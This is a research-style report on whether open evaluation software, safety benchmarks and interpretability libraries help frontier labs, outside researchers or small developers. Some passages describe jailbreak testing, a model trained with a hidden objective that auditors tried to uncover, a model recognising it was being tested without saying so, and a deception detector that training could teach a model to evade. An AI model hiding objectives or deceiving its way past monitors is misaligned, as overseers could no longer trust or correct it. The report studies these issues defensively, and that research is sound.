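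The maintainers' own checks have limits. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, explain that contributors run a frontier model on part of each test and look for a score within 5% of the published one. To save money, they often use a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10% to 20% of the items. Differences larger than 5% are fairly common because the original researchers often don't publish their exact settings.

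Small samples make this check unreliable. Suppose a contributor draws 100 questions from a much larger set on which the model gets half right. Even if the code is correct, chance will move the score by more than five percentage points about three times in ten. A fault that lowers scores by five points could also go unnoticed. Abbas and colleagues also warn that an error in a shared collection can spread to everyone who uses it, whereas separately written versions are less likely to contain the same mistake.

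By 2026 the collection had more than 120 evaluations, too many to maintain to a high standard in one package. In Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the maintainers announced that they would stop accepting code for new evaluations from 8 May. Authors now keep their code in their own repositories and add an entry to a shared register. Users can see the results of quality tests, but most failures don't prevent a listing. This makes it easier to publish an evaluation but leaves more of the checking to the people who run it. UK AISI has staff who can do that work, while a small developer probably has to trust the evaluation without checking it or do without it.

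### What laboratories get back

Outside users repair and extend the software. A UK AISI engineer says that bug reports and requests from users of Inspect Evals have guided the development of Inspect itself. Apollo Research was discussing improvements to how Inspect handles settings and checks data types. One outside contributor reports on Manifund, a project-funding site, that they made 25 contributions to Inspect Evals and added features to Inspect, including support for two of Google's Gemini agent products. Meridian Labs based some of its software on this person's work.

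Google benefits from that support because evaluators can test its agents more easily. But this kind of work costs money. One Manifund request to fund a month of full-time work on Inspect put the equivalent industry salary at about $15,000. Charitable and public money therefore pays for some improvements that also help very rich companies.

New test scenarios could help a laboratory more than bug fixes. Anthropic added 70 seed instructions in Petri 2.0 and asked outsiders to write more, which it called one of the most valuable ways to extend the work. An outsider may think of a situation that nobody at the company considered, and Anthropic can use it to test new models for years. Anthropic doesn't say how many scenarios outsiders have sent.

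Open projects also train people whom laboratories might hire. Anthropic developed Petri through MATS and its own fellowship programme. For Inspect Evals, Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into five-week groups, with one manager for every five to ten engineers, to turn published benchmarks into working code. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the coordination. These volunteers know Inspect before a laboratory interviews them, but there is little evidence that laboratories recruit from these projects. Arcadia Impact's 2025 staff list included one engineer who also did contract work for Anthropic and another who had come from UK AISI, so people do move between these organisations, though not necessarily because of the training.

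Shared software also makes it easier to compare models. Suppose two models answer the same 400 questions, and one gets 280 right while the other gets 264, a difference of 4 percentage points. With only the totals, the margin of error is about 6.5 points either way, so the difference could be chance. Now suppose someone checks the logs and finds that the models differed on only 40 questions, of which the first model got 28 right and the second 12. The margin shrinks to about 3 points, so the first model's lead is probably real. A laboratory can do this for a rival's model if both sets of answers are public, and Epoch AI publishes logs for many of the benchmarks it runs.

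Comparisons can also serve as advertising. When Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Readers have reason to be wary when a company's model comes first on the company's own test. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, partly so that people will see the results as neutral.

However, using the same benchmark doesn't guarantee the same score. Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, a gap it attributes to different settings. Epoch AI also found that three older open-weight models scored 15% or less, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often failed to write their answers in the required format. A small developer whose model has this problem could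 mistake it for a lack of knowledge unless someone reads the log.

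## Who uses public safety benchmarks?

Outside researchers seem to be the main users of public safety benchmarks. Frontier developers publish few scores on them and rely mostly on private tests, which nobody else can run. Small developers may benefit most from free tests, but the evidence hardly covers them.

### What developers publish about their own models

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by the Stanford University institute HAI, lists the benchmark results that developers published for seven well-known models. It covers nine capability benchmarks, such as tests of science and programming, and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks. The responsible AI benchmarks include BBQ, which tests for social bias; Cybench, which contains hacking exercises; and StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks.

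| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The developers published 36 of 63 possible capability scores, but only 5 of 63 responsible-AI scores. Only OpenAI published a StrongREJECT score, for GPT-5.2, so customers can't use the developers' own figures to compare any two of these models on that benchmark.

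Stanford HAI adds that an empty cell doesn't mean a laboratory ignored the problem. Laboratories run internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests, but they rarely disclose results on a shared set of benchmarks. The count also depends on which nine benchmarks the Index chose. Most date from 2024 or earlier, and a developer that published scores only on other public safety tests would have an empty row.

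More recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, follow much the same pattern. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no StrongREJECT score. OpenAI used a fixed set of hostile prompts written by its own attacker models, and a second test in which attackers adapt over several turns. For harmful requests, it used difficult conversations from real use of its products because its earlier tests had become too easy. It ran one test of hidden instructions with an outside organization, Gray Swan.

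Private tests like these are hard to interpret. OpenAI says that its older models were bound to do worse on the fixed jailbreak set because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Suppose two models each fail against 10% of all attacks, but not the same 10%. On a test containing only attacks that beat the first model, that model scores zero and the second scores about 90%, although they are equally robust. OpenAI took half its prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. That helps to show whether the model learned to resist more than familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the advantage over older models.

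Anthropic uses both public and private tests. The contents page of its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists BBQ and two public cybersecurity benchmarks alongside evaluations of harmful requests, child safety and mental health. A developer that chooses its own tests does sometimes publish unfavorable results. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with what it calls its standard set of safety evaluations and reported that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

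A frontier developer may run a public benchmark but trust a private version more. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it then built an internal version from 20 more recent flaws. A frontier developer can therefore copy a public benchmark's design even after its items have stopped being informative. A small developer without security specialists would struggle to do this.

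### Outsiders publish more, mostly about popular models

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers released with their models with 248 sources published later, 211 of them produced entirely by third parties. The comparison covered seven topics, including bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, privacy, energy use, and the working conditions of people who label data. Each report or source scored 0 on a topic if it gave no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

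The researchers' method of collecting sources probably exaggerates this gap. They searched for third-party papers topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so nearly every paper covered its topic substantially. But they counted developers' reports even when those reports didn't cover the topic. Developers' low average score is therefore good evidence that they leave topics out, but weaker evidence that they describe their tests badly when they do run them. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

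Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues also give averages for individual developers:

| Developer | All seven topics | Sensitive content only |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.75 |
| Cohere | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| BigScience | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 1.29 |
| EleutherAI | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| Mistral AI | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Larger developers didn't always score higher. BigScience, a research collaboration staffed largely by volunteers, scored higher overall than OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cohere, a much smaller company than Google, came close to Meta. But the seven topics include energy use and financial cost, which safety benchmarks don't usually measure. On sensitive content, which is closer to what those benchmarks measure, BigScience and the non-profit EleutherAI scored well below the largest companies. This may be because companies worried about their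 reputations tend to focus on toxic output, as one of the researchers' ten interviewees suggested. Some of these averages cover only a few models, so small differences mean little.

The interviews suggest that commercial pressure also affects what developers test. One employee of a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A non-profit developer cited a lack of research staff. Reporting can also get worse over time. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for the most recent release that Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined.

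Third parties tested American models most, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues think this mainly reflects popularity, although there is little reliable data on how many people use closed models. The maker of a popular model can therefore expect outsiders to test it at their own expense, but a small developer may publish a model that nobody else tests, even if every benchmark it needs is free.

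*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, which also suggests that outsiders do most of the public safety testing. The developer was the only source for 0.8% of the safety results, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents and 12.5% for general tests. These figures count results rather than users, and one research group can run the same benchmark on hundreds of models. The collection also over-represents frontier-scale models, so it can't show how often small developers test their own models.

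These outside results rarely get a second check. Across all subjects, only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. In 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders gave about 17% of them.

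### Inside companies, benchmarks rarely settle a decision

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. The interviewees included academics, policy researchers, engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, for example a new version with the old one. Teams could respond to a bad score by looking for a mistake or even ending a project, but they seldom considered a good score enough to justify a launch. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Academics relied on scores more, because beating the previous best result could get a paper published.

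Several participants found that general benchmarks were a poor fit for their safety problems. One researcher in industry couldn't use public tests because his company had its own policy on what counted as safe. Another, who worked on medical models, found that multiple-choice scores didn't predict well how a model would perform in a clinic. Both were developing their own benchmarks.

A small company may not be able to afford to build its own benchmark. One chief technology officer told Hardy and colleagues that no existing benchmark covered the kind of data his customers cared about. His company checked its models' output by hand instead of building one. That can work for one product with a few typical uses, but a person reading ordinary answers is unlikely to find a fault that only a determined attacker would trigger.

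People who create safety benchmarks often don't know what happens to them after release. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark creators in universities and companies. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but still couldn't tell whether any developers or start-ups had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive, partly because he heard so little from users. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publication. This is weak evidence, because there were only five interviews and the researchers found most of the participants through their own contacts. But it suggests that creators are less likely to maintain a benchmark if the companies using it don't tell them.

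The industry participants didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on red-teaming, records of how people used the product, and users' complaints and comments. Li and colleagues point out that companies rarely share such internal evaluations or let outsiders examine them.

OpenAI could build tests for Astra from its users' conversations, but a start-up preparing its first release has no such conversations to use. A public benchmark may be the only ready-made test the start-up has, which would make it more useful to the start-up than to a frontier developer that considers it too crude.

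### Can a team without specialists run them?

The start-up still has to get the benchmark working. Of the 31 benchmarks Chu and colleagues studied, seven supplied no code to run. Of the other 24, 12 ran without changes (39% of all 31), nine ran after repairs, and three still failed after four hours. Those that ran took about two hours each on average, including debugging.

The most common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that didn't exist on the tester's computer. Two doctoral researchers tried every benchmark separately and only the better result counted, so people from other fields would probably have taken longer. A coding agent can now make many of these repairs, so the problem is less serious for a small team than it was when most of these benchmarks came out, though it is harder to notice when a repair has changed what the test measures.

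Many benchmarks also seem not to have been updated since publication. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 safety benchmarks and classes the code repositories of 137 of them (about 70%) as stale. Solanke doesn't define "stale", and an old repository may still be usable, especially if it is little more than a list of prompts. Code that sends those prompts to a company's model is more likely to break when the company updates its software, as Chu and colleagues note.

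Language is a more basic obstacle for some small developers. Solanke found that 165 of the 195 benchmarks were only in English. A university group training a model for Swahili speakers may have to translate a test and then check that the translated prompts are still provocative in the intended way.

The scores are also hard to interpret because benchmarks use similar names for measures that reward opposite behaviour. In Solanke's catalogue, one benchmark measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a high refusal rate is good, while another measures how often it refuses harmless ones, so a high rate is bad. Benchmarks also differ in how they calculate attack success rate. Some count every successful attack, while others count several successes as one if they used the same strategy. A team that compares these scores directly could easily choose the wrong model.

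Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Such a rate doesn't tell a company how often its users will see a harmful answer, because that also depends on how often people ask for one. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real conversations that contain that kind of request:

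estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In one example, an older Claude model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Self-harm appeared in 0.05% of a set of real conversations, and hate or toxicity in 0.14%. Multiplying each failure rate by how often the topic appeared gives an estimated failure frequency of about 1 in 90,000 requests for self-harm (0.022 × 0.0005) and about 1 in 15,000 for hate or toxicity (0.049 × 0.0014). The failure rate for hate or toxicity is roughly twice that for self-harm, but the estimated frequency is six times as high. Frequency isn't the same as harm, since one bad answer about self-harm could do far more damage than several rude ones.

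The calculation is simple, but the company has to know what its own users ask. A start-up without logs has to use figures from someone else's product, which might be very different. The same review found that 81% of the benchmarks tested only for known risks defined in advance, so a company can score well and still not know about problems that nobody thought to test for.

### What the authors get

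Authors gain citations and recognition from a popular benchmark, but building it well doesn't seem to bring them more of either. Chu and colleagues found no significant relationship between a benchmark's citations and standard measures of code quality. Citations per day correlated strongly with the prominence of the benchmark's best-known author (rank correlation of 0.71). Papers whose code ran were also cited more often than papers with no available code, so there is some reward for making a benchmark work at all.

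This doesn't prove that researchers choose benchmarks by the names on the paper, because well-known authors may pick more important problems or have better ideas for tests. A citation also doesn't prove use, since a paper can mention a benchmark without running it. But a small developer that picks the most famous benchmark shouldn't assume its code is more reliable.

Attention also seems concentrated on a few tests. Solanke put only 7 of the 195 benchmarks in the "Popular" tier, which requires clear standing in the field or a strong citation record. Scores are more useful when many models have taken the same test, but this concentration leaves most benchmark authors with little attention for their work and less reason to maintain it.

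### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can benefit from a large supply of benchmarks by running many and publishing only the flattering results. Suppose two models are equally safe, so each is equally likely to score higher on any of nine benchmarks. If the results are independent, the first model has a 91% chance of scoring higher on at least three. Its developer can advertise those results and leave out the rest without publishing any false numbers.

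*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation appears safe by publishing measures that do little to improve safety. One of Li and colleagues' participants similarly suspected that companies often developed and publicised safety benchmarks as part of a public-relations campaign.

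It is hard to say how often this happens, because an empty cell in the AI Index could mean that a developer hid a bad score, dropped an old test because it was too easy, or never ran the test. The interviews by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues give more direct evidence about motives. One participant said bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said companies don't report on their environmental effects because they don't want to look bad. Neither was talking about jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, which customers and governments ask more questions about.

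Public benchmarks also make it harder for developers to hide a bad result. If a developer doesn't report its model's StrongREJECT score, anyone with access to the model can run the test and publish the score. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with the company's private collection of difficult conversations. A private test may measure safety better, but it gives the developer more control over what the public learns.

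Outside evaluators seem to benefit most from public safety benchmarks. They can test a company's model without asking the company to design or share the test, and most public safety results appear to come from them. Frontier developers need the benchmarks less because they can build their own. A small developer with an obscure model has to do its own testing. Outsiders may never notice if its model is unsafe, and the developer may have no independent result to show a customer if the model is unusually safe.

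## Who gains from open interpretability libraries?

Universities and non-profits are the best-documented users of open interpretability libraries. Frontier developers have gained both methods and trained researchers, but there is hardly any evidence about small developers. Most public benchmarks require only the ability to send a model questions, but interpretability libraries also need its weights, because they read and alter the numbers inside the network. Outsiders can therefore use them on open-weight models but not closed ones, while laboratories can try outsiders' discoveries on their own models.

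### Record, change, compare

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. An interpretability library lets a researcher run the model once and record the activations, then run it again with some of them changed. If the output changes, those activations can influence it.

In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a researcher gives Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then produces a word such as "lie" where it would have produced "truth". The experiment shows that these neurons can reverse the answer, but not that they normally do, because the researcher chose the value.

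After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, one of the main interpretability libraries, because he found the existing open tools poor. He took its core features from Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool. TransformerLens can now load more than 9,000 open models and lets users record, edit, remove or replace the models' activations. Nanda says that many open research problems need only a small model and an online notebook.

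Large models are harder to study. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory, so it has to be spread over many processors. NNsight, the library in the Llama example, can send an experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service partly funded by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps models loaded and runs several people's experiments on the same copy. In its developers' tests, using NDIF was faster than loading the model oneself for models with 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF thus gives small teams one of the complementary assets they usually lack.

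Researchers have often found single neurons hard to interpret, so many of them train sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The first turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. The second tries to rebuild x from those features. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the penalty for using many features. A person or another model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.

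Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 supplies ready-made autoencoders for Gemma 3. For most purposes, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends versions with 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. If a layer has 5,000 activations, an autoencoder this size has about 2.6 billion parameters (2 × 5,000 × 262,000), and Google DeepMind trained several for every layer of ten models. People who want to train their own can use the SAELens library, and Neuronpedia lets visitors explore features without writing code.

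Anthropic's circuit-tracing code, released in 2025 for use on open-weight models, draws an attribution graph, a chart of the features that contributed to an answer and how strongly each affected the next. The method relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what part of a layer does instead of rebuilding its activations. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for every layer, but drawing the graphs can still take a great deal of compute for the bigger models.

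### Outsiders can't open a closed model

Customers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can send inputs and receive outputs, but as NDIF points out, they can't observe or alter anything in between. They therefore can't use any of the methods described above on these models.

One experiment suggests how much this limits an outside auditor. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. According to a summary in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, the team with only ordinary API access failed. Another team had no sparse autoencoders, but it could search the training data and write the opening words of the model's reply. It found the objective by starting a private note for the model to continue. Access seems to have mattered more than any particular interpretability tool, although one team per set of conditions is a very small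 sample.

Findings about open models can still help a frontier developer. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that even a short Anthropic transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret. As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, they tested averaging the activations over each turn of conversation, using an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were less accurate for picking out one turn from ten (74% against 95%). Anthropic can try the method on Claude, but a university group that improves it can't.

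A company that publishes a method can also benefit when outsiders improve it. Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. An improved version, the R-lens, appeared on the public forum LessWrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) then built that improvement into Anthropic's next version, the J++ lens. They released the code and the finished lenses, with a demonstration on an open Qwen model, so outsiders can use the new version too.

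Companies could reduce the asymmetry without publishing weights. A service like NDIF runs the experiment where the model is stored and sends back only the results, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could feasibly offer this for closed models. Such a service would need safeguards, since activations might help a competitor copy the model. Companies have been reluctant to give outsiders deep access. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list from 2024, records that Anthropic had given it to one outside researcher and that Google DeepMind had given none to its frontier models.

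### Who uses the libraries

The TransformerLens manual lists eight research papers that used the library, most or all of them from around 2023. They cover subjects such as how a small network suddenly learns arithmetic and how to find circuits automatically. At least one author, Stella Biderman, worked for a small developer, the non-profit EleutherAI. She co-wrote a paper on reading a model's predictions at its middle layers, which was research into how models work rather than a repair to a model that EleutherAI had released.

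The wider field includes companies, non-profits and universities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, METR, EleutherAI, Harvard and MIT. Their affiliations show that laboratory staff and outsiders work on the same problems, though not which software they use.

Most interpretability research has used weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Better open models were already available, so the researchers suspect that engineering and computing costs were partly responsible. The papers came from an existing survey, which may have missed some work, and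 the figures are more than two years old. But *NDIF: An Open Tool Ecosystem*, a 2026 conference abstract, still says that most studies use small models.

This weakens the argument that frontier developers benefit from academic findings for free. A finding about a small model may not hold for one that is hundreds of times larger, and only the larger model's developer can check. The developer benefits from any finding that holds, and outside researchers may never learn which ones didn't.

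The best evidence that frontier developers benefit comes from hiring. Two of the papers on the TransformerLens list have Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai as first authors, and Callum McDougall wrote a widely used set of tutorials for the library. By December 2025 all three had co-written, with Nanda and others, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the plans of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Google DeepMind might have hired them anyway, but free software let them produce work that an employer could judge. StefanHex, who wrote a TransformerLens tutorial during a training programme in 2022, promises to get readers up to speed in a weekend. Small developers can hire from the same pool but will struggle to match a large laboratory's salaries.

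It is much harder to find a small developer that changed a released model because of one of these libraries. As with evaluation software, the lack of reports proves little, because TransformerLens lists research and NDIF asks users to get in touch about publications, not product fixes. The same caution applies to SAELens, Neuronpedia and the circuit-tracing code. Google DeepMind says that the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucination, on finding secret information in a model and on training safer models, but it doesn't name a product that improved.

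A case at Anthropic shows what good evidence would look like. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated using a new tool that turns the model's activations into text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The text suggested that the model was persistently representing the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A small developer could make the same kind of mistake, and a similar account from one would be strong evidence that the free tools help.

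Ready-made interpretability tools should appeal to small developers, who usually start from someone else's open model, but the tools may fit less well once a developer trains that model further. Further training changes a model's activations, which is why Gemma Scope 2 has separate autoencoders for the basic and chat versions of each model. A company that trains Gemma on its own customer records would need some expertise to check whether the published features still fit.

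### The argument over publishing

Some researchers doubt that all of this work should be public. They worry that a better understanding of neural networks will help people build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to make them safe.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, argue that publishing lets more people work on the problem, helps newcomers get noticed and exposes mistakes to criticism. They also warn that a discovery might directly improve a model's design, give someone else an idea for improving it, or let developers test changes faster, and that publication is almost impossible to undo. They recommend deciding case by case. Researchers should publish low-risk work widely, but first show work with a high potential for misuse to a few trusted people.

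Both sides argue from the fact that far more people work on making models capable than on interpreting them. One commenter on the article concluded that publishing must be good for relative progress because it speeds up the smaller field. Another researcher drew the opposite conclusion in the replies to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 post about one disputed example. The researcher argued that if most readers want to build stronger models, most uses of a discovery will serve that purpose.

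A third participant pointed out that the number of readers alone doesn't determine who gains. Another way to make a model more capable may add very little if many already exist, while a single good way to make it safe could be very valuable if there are hardly any. That seems right, but nobody in either discussion had measured the two effects.

The disputed example is H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos, a network design from December 2022. Most language models use attention, which compares each token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 mostly replaces attention with a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text, so the computation grows only a little faster than the length.

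H3's designers credited Anthropic's research on induction heads, the parts of a network that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Patel" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head looks back to the first "Mrs" and raises the chance of "Patel". The designers used this mechanism to sketch how a two-layer attention model could solve a memory task: seeing pairs of symbols and later recalling the partner of one of them. They then built a state space layer that could do the same. The paper on Hyena, a later design, also acknowledged research into how such models work.

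So interpretability did contribute to a capability paper, though perhaps only slightly, since the designers called their sketch informal and might have solved the memory task without it. Chan replied that earlier designs had also credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew none had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. He also warned that a single success could have a very large effect, so a run of harmless cases offers only limited reassurance.

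The 2023 post predicted that this type of design was unlikely to become the state of the art, but state space models have lasted better than that might suggest. TransformerLens now has experimental support for two generations of Mamba, a later state space model that drew on H3, and its manual mentions Jamba and Falcon-H1, which combine state space layers with attention. This makes the example somewhat more serious than it looked in 2023, but doesn't show how much of the later work depended on induction heads.

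In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts says that sustained study of attention, including the way some tokens attract far more of it than expected, has led to many fundamental improvements in models. He counts this work as interpretability, though much of it was informal analysis. If he is right, those who worry about capabilities have better examples than H3. His examples also suggest that people who want stronger models will study model internals whether or not safety researchers publish.

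None of this is a strong reason to withhold the libraries. The H3 designers borrowed an idea from a published paper, so keeping TransformerLens private wouldn't have stopped them. Secrecy also harms software more than it harms a single idea. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's article quoted the writer 1a3orn's argument that technology becomes good "because it is used", through thousands of small repairs and complaints. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily.

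Keeping an interpretability method secret may not delay others for long. While Anthropic was preparing its paper on turning activations into text, a researcher named Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related method.

Hobbhahn and Chan also raise a danger unrelated to capabilities. If researchers publish a tool for detecting deception, a developer might train its model until the tool no longer flags it, and the model might still deceive in ways the tool doesn't cover. They therefore suggest keeping some methods in reserve.

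### Which of Anthropic's monitors can outsiders get?

By the end of 2026, interpretability had become part of Anthropic's routine safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks and now favours research that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss something. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into words, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

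The natural language autoencoder, the tool behind the Russian case, is of this type. It consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a paragraph of text, and the second reconstructs the activations from that paragraph alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which pushes the first model to put useful information into the paragraph.

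Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They found signs that the model was treating a conversation as a test even when its answers didn't mention this. But the tool's paragraphs contain errors. For example, given a text about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king who isn't in the text. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm important findings by other means.

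Outsiders can download training code and trained interpretability tools for several popular open models, and can try the tools on Neuronpedia. They can't examine Claude this way because they don't have access to its activations, and they still wouldn't if Anthropic published all of its monitoring software.

A small developer that uses one of those open models can try the tool cheaply. A developer with a different model has to train its own version, as with Gemma Scope 2. The tool has two parts. The first is as large as the model under study, and the second contains that model's layers up to the point where the researcher takes the activations. If that point is two-thirds of the way through a 27-billion-parameter model, the developer has to train about 45 billion parameters (27 + 18) and run the original model as well.

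Cheaper methods may suit small developers better. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, draws the same lesson for his own team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Google DeepMind's team had already made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2, so the free tools that cost the most to build aren't necessarily the ones a small developer most needs.

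Using individual neurons may take even less compute, because they come with the model and need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in open-weight models, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search and steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had been trained further, and many small developers make their products by training existing models this way. However, a classifier trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than the neurons did, and a developer can use one without looking inside the model.

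## Have open tools brought small developers to the same level of safety?

The evidence doesn't show that small developers have reached the same level of safety as large ones. Some open-weight models now score about as well as closed ones on familiar tests that use undisguised harmful requests. They usually do worse on harder tests, and nobody has repeated any one of those tests for long enough to show whether the gap is closing.

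A free tool improves safety only if a developer gets it, runs it, and releases a safer model or product as a result. Developers can usually just download the tool. Few small developers publish anything about how they then use it, but the non-profit Ai2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done so in detail.

### Ai2's free safety data

Ai2, a laboratory in Seattle, calls itself "a smaller lab", but it trained its 32-billion-parameter model on 1,024 high-end processors, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

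In 2024 Ai2 released WildJailbreak, a set of training examples that includes plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that look suspicious. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compares the same model trained with and without these examples. Adding them improved its score on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, by 85.1% in relative terms, with little effect on its general abilities. Even 2,000 examples made a significant difference, so a developer with very little computing power could benefit. The harmless examples were important too, because models trained only on harmful ones began to refuse too much.

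This is the clearest evidence that a free resource can produce a safer model. The quality of the data also matters, since earlier public safety data gave mediocre results.

Ai2 tested its Olmo 3 models on ten public safety benchmarks, using six during development and saving four for later. On the test prompts from WildJailbreak, one of the six used during development, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct refused 69.1% of harmful requests and answered 98.0% of harmless ones. Qwen 3 8B, a similar-sized model from the much richer Alibaba, refused 21.2% and answered 99.3%. Olmo's lead was far smaller on StrongREJECT, one of the four saved benchmarks (88.1 against 83.5), and Olmo did worse than Qwen on the bias test BBQ. Ai2 also had an advantage on WildJailbreak, because it had written the prompts and its own guard model, WildGuard, judged the answers.

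A small developer can therefore match or beat a rich company's model of the same size on some safety tests. But Ai2 didn't include a closed frontier model in the comparison, so the results don't show whether small developers have caught up with the frontier. The previous 7-billion-parameter Olmo also refused more of WildJailbreak's harmful requests (76.8%) than the newer version, though it did worse on HarmBench.

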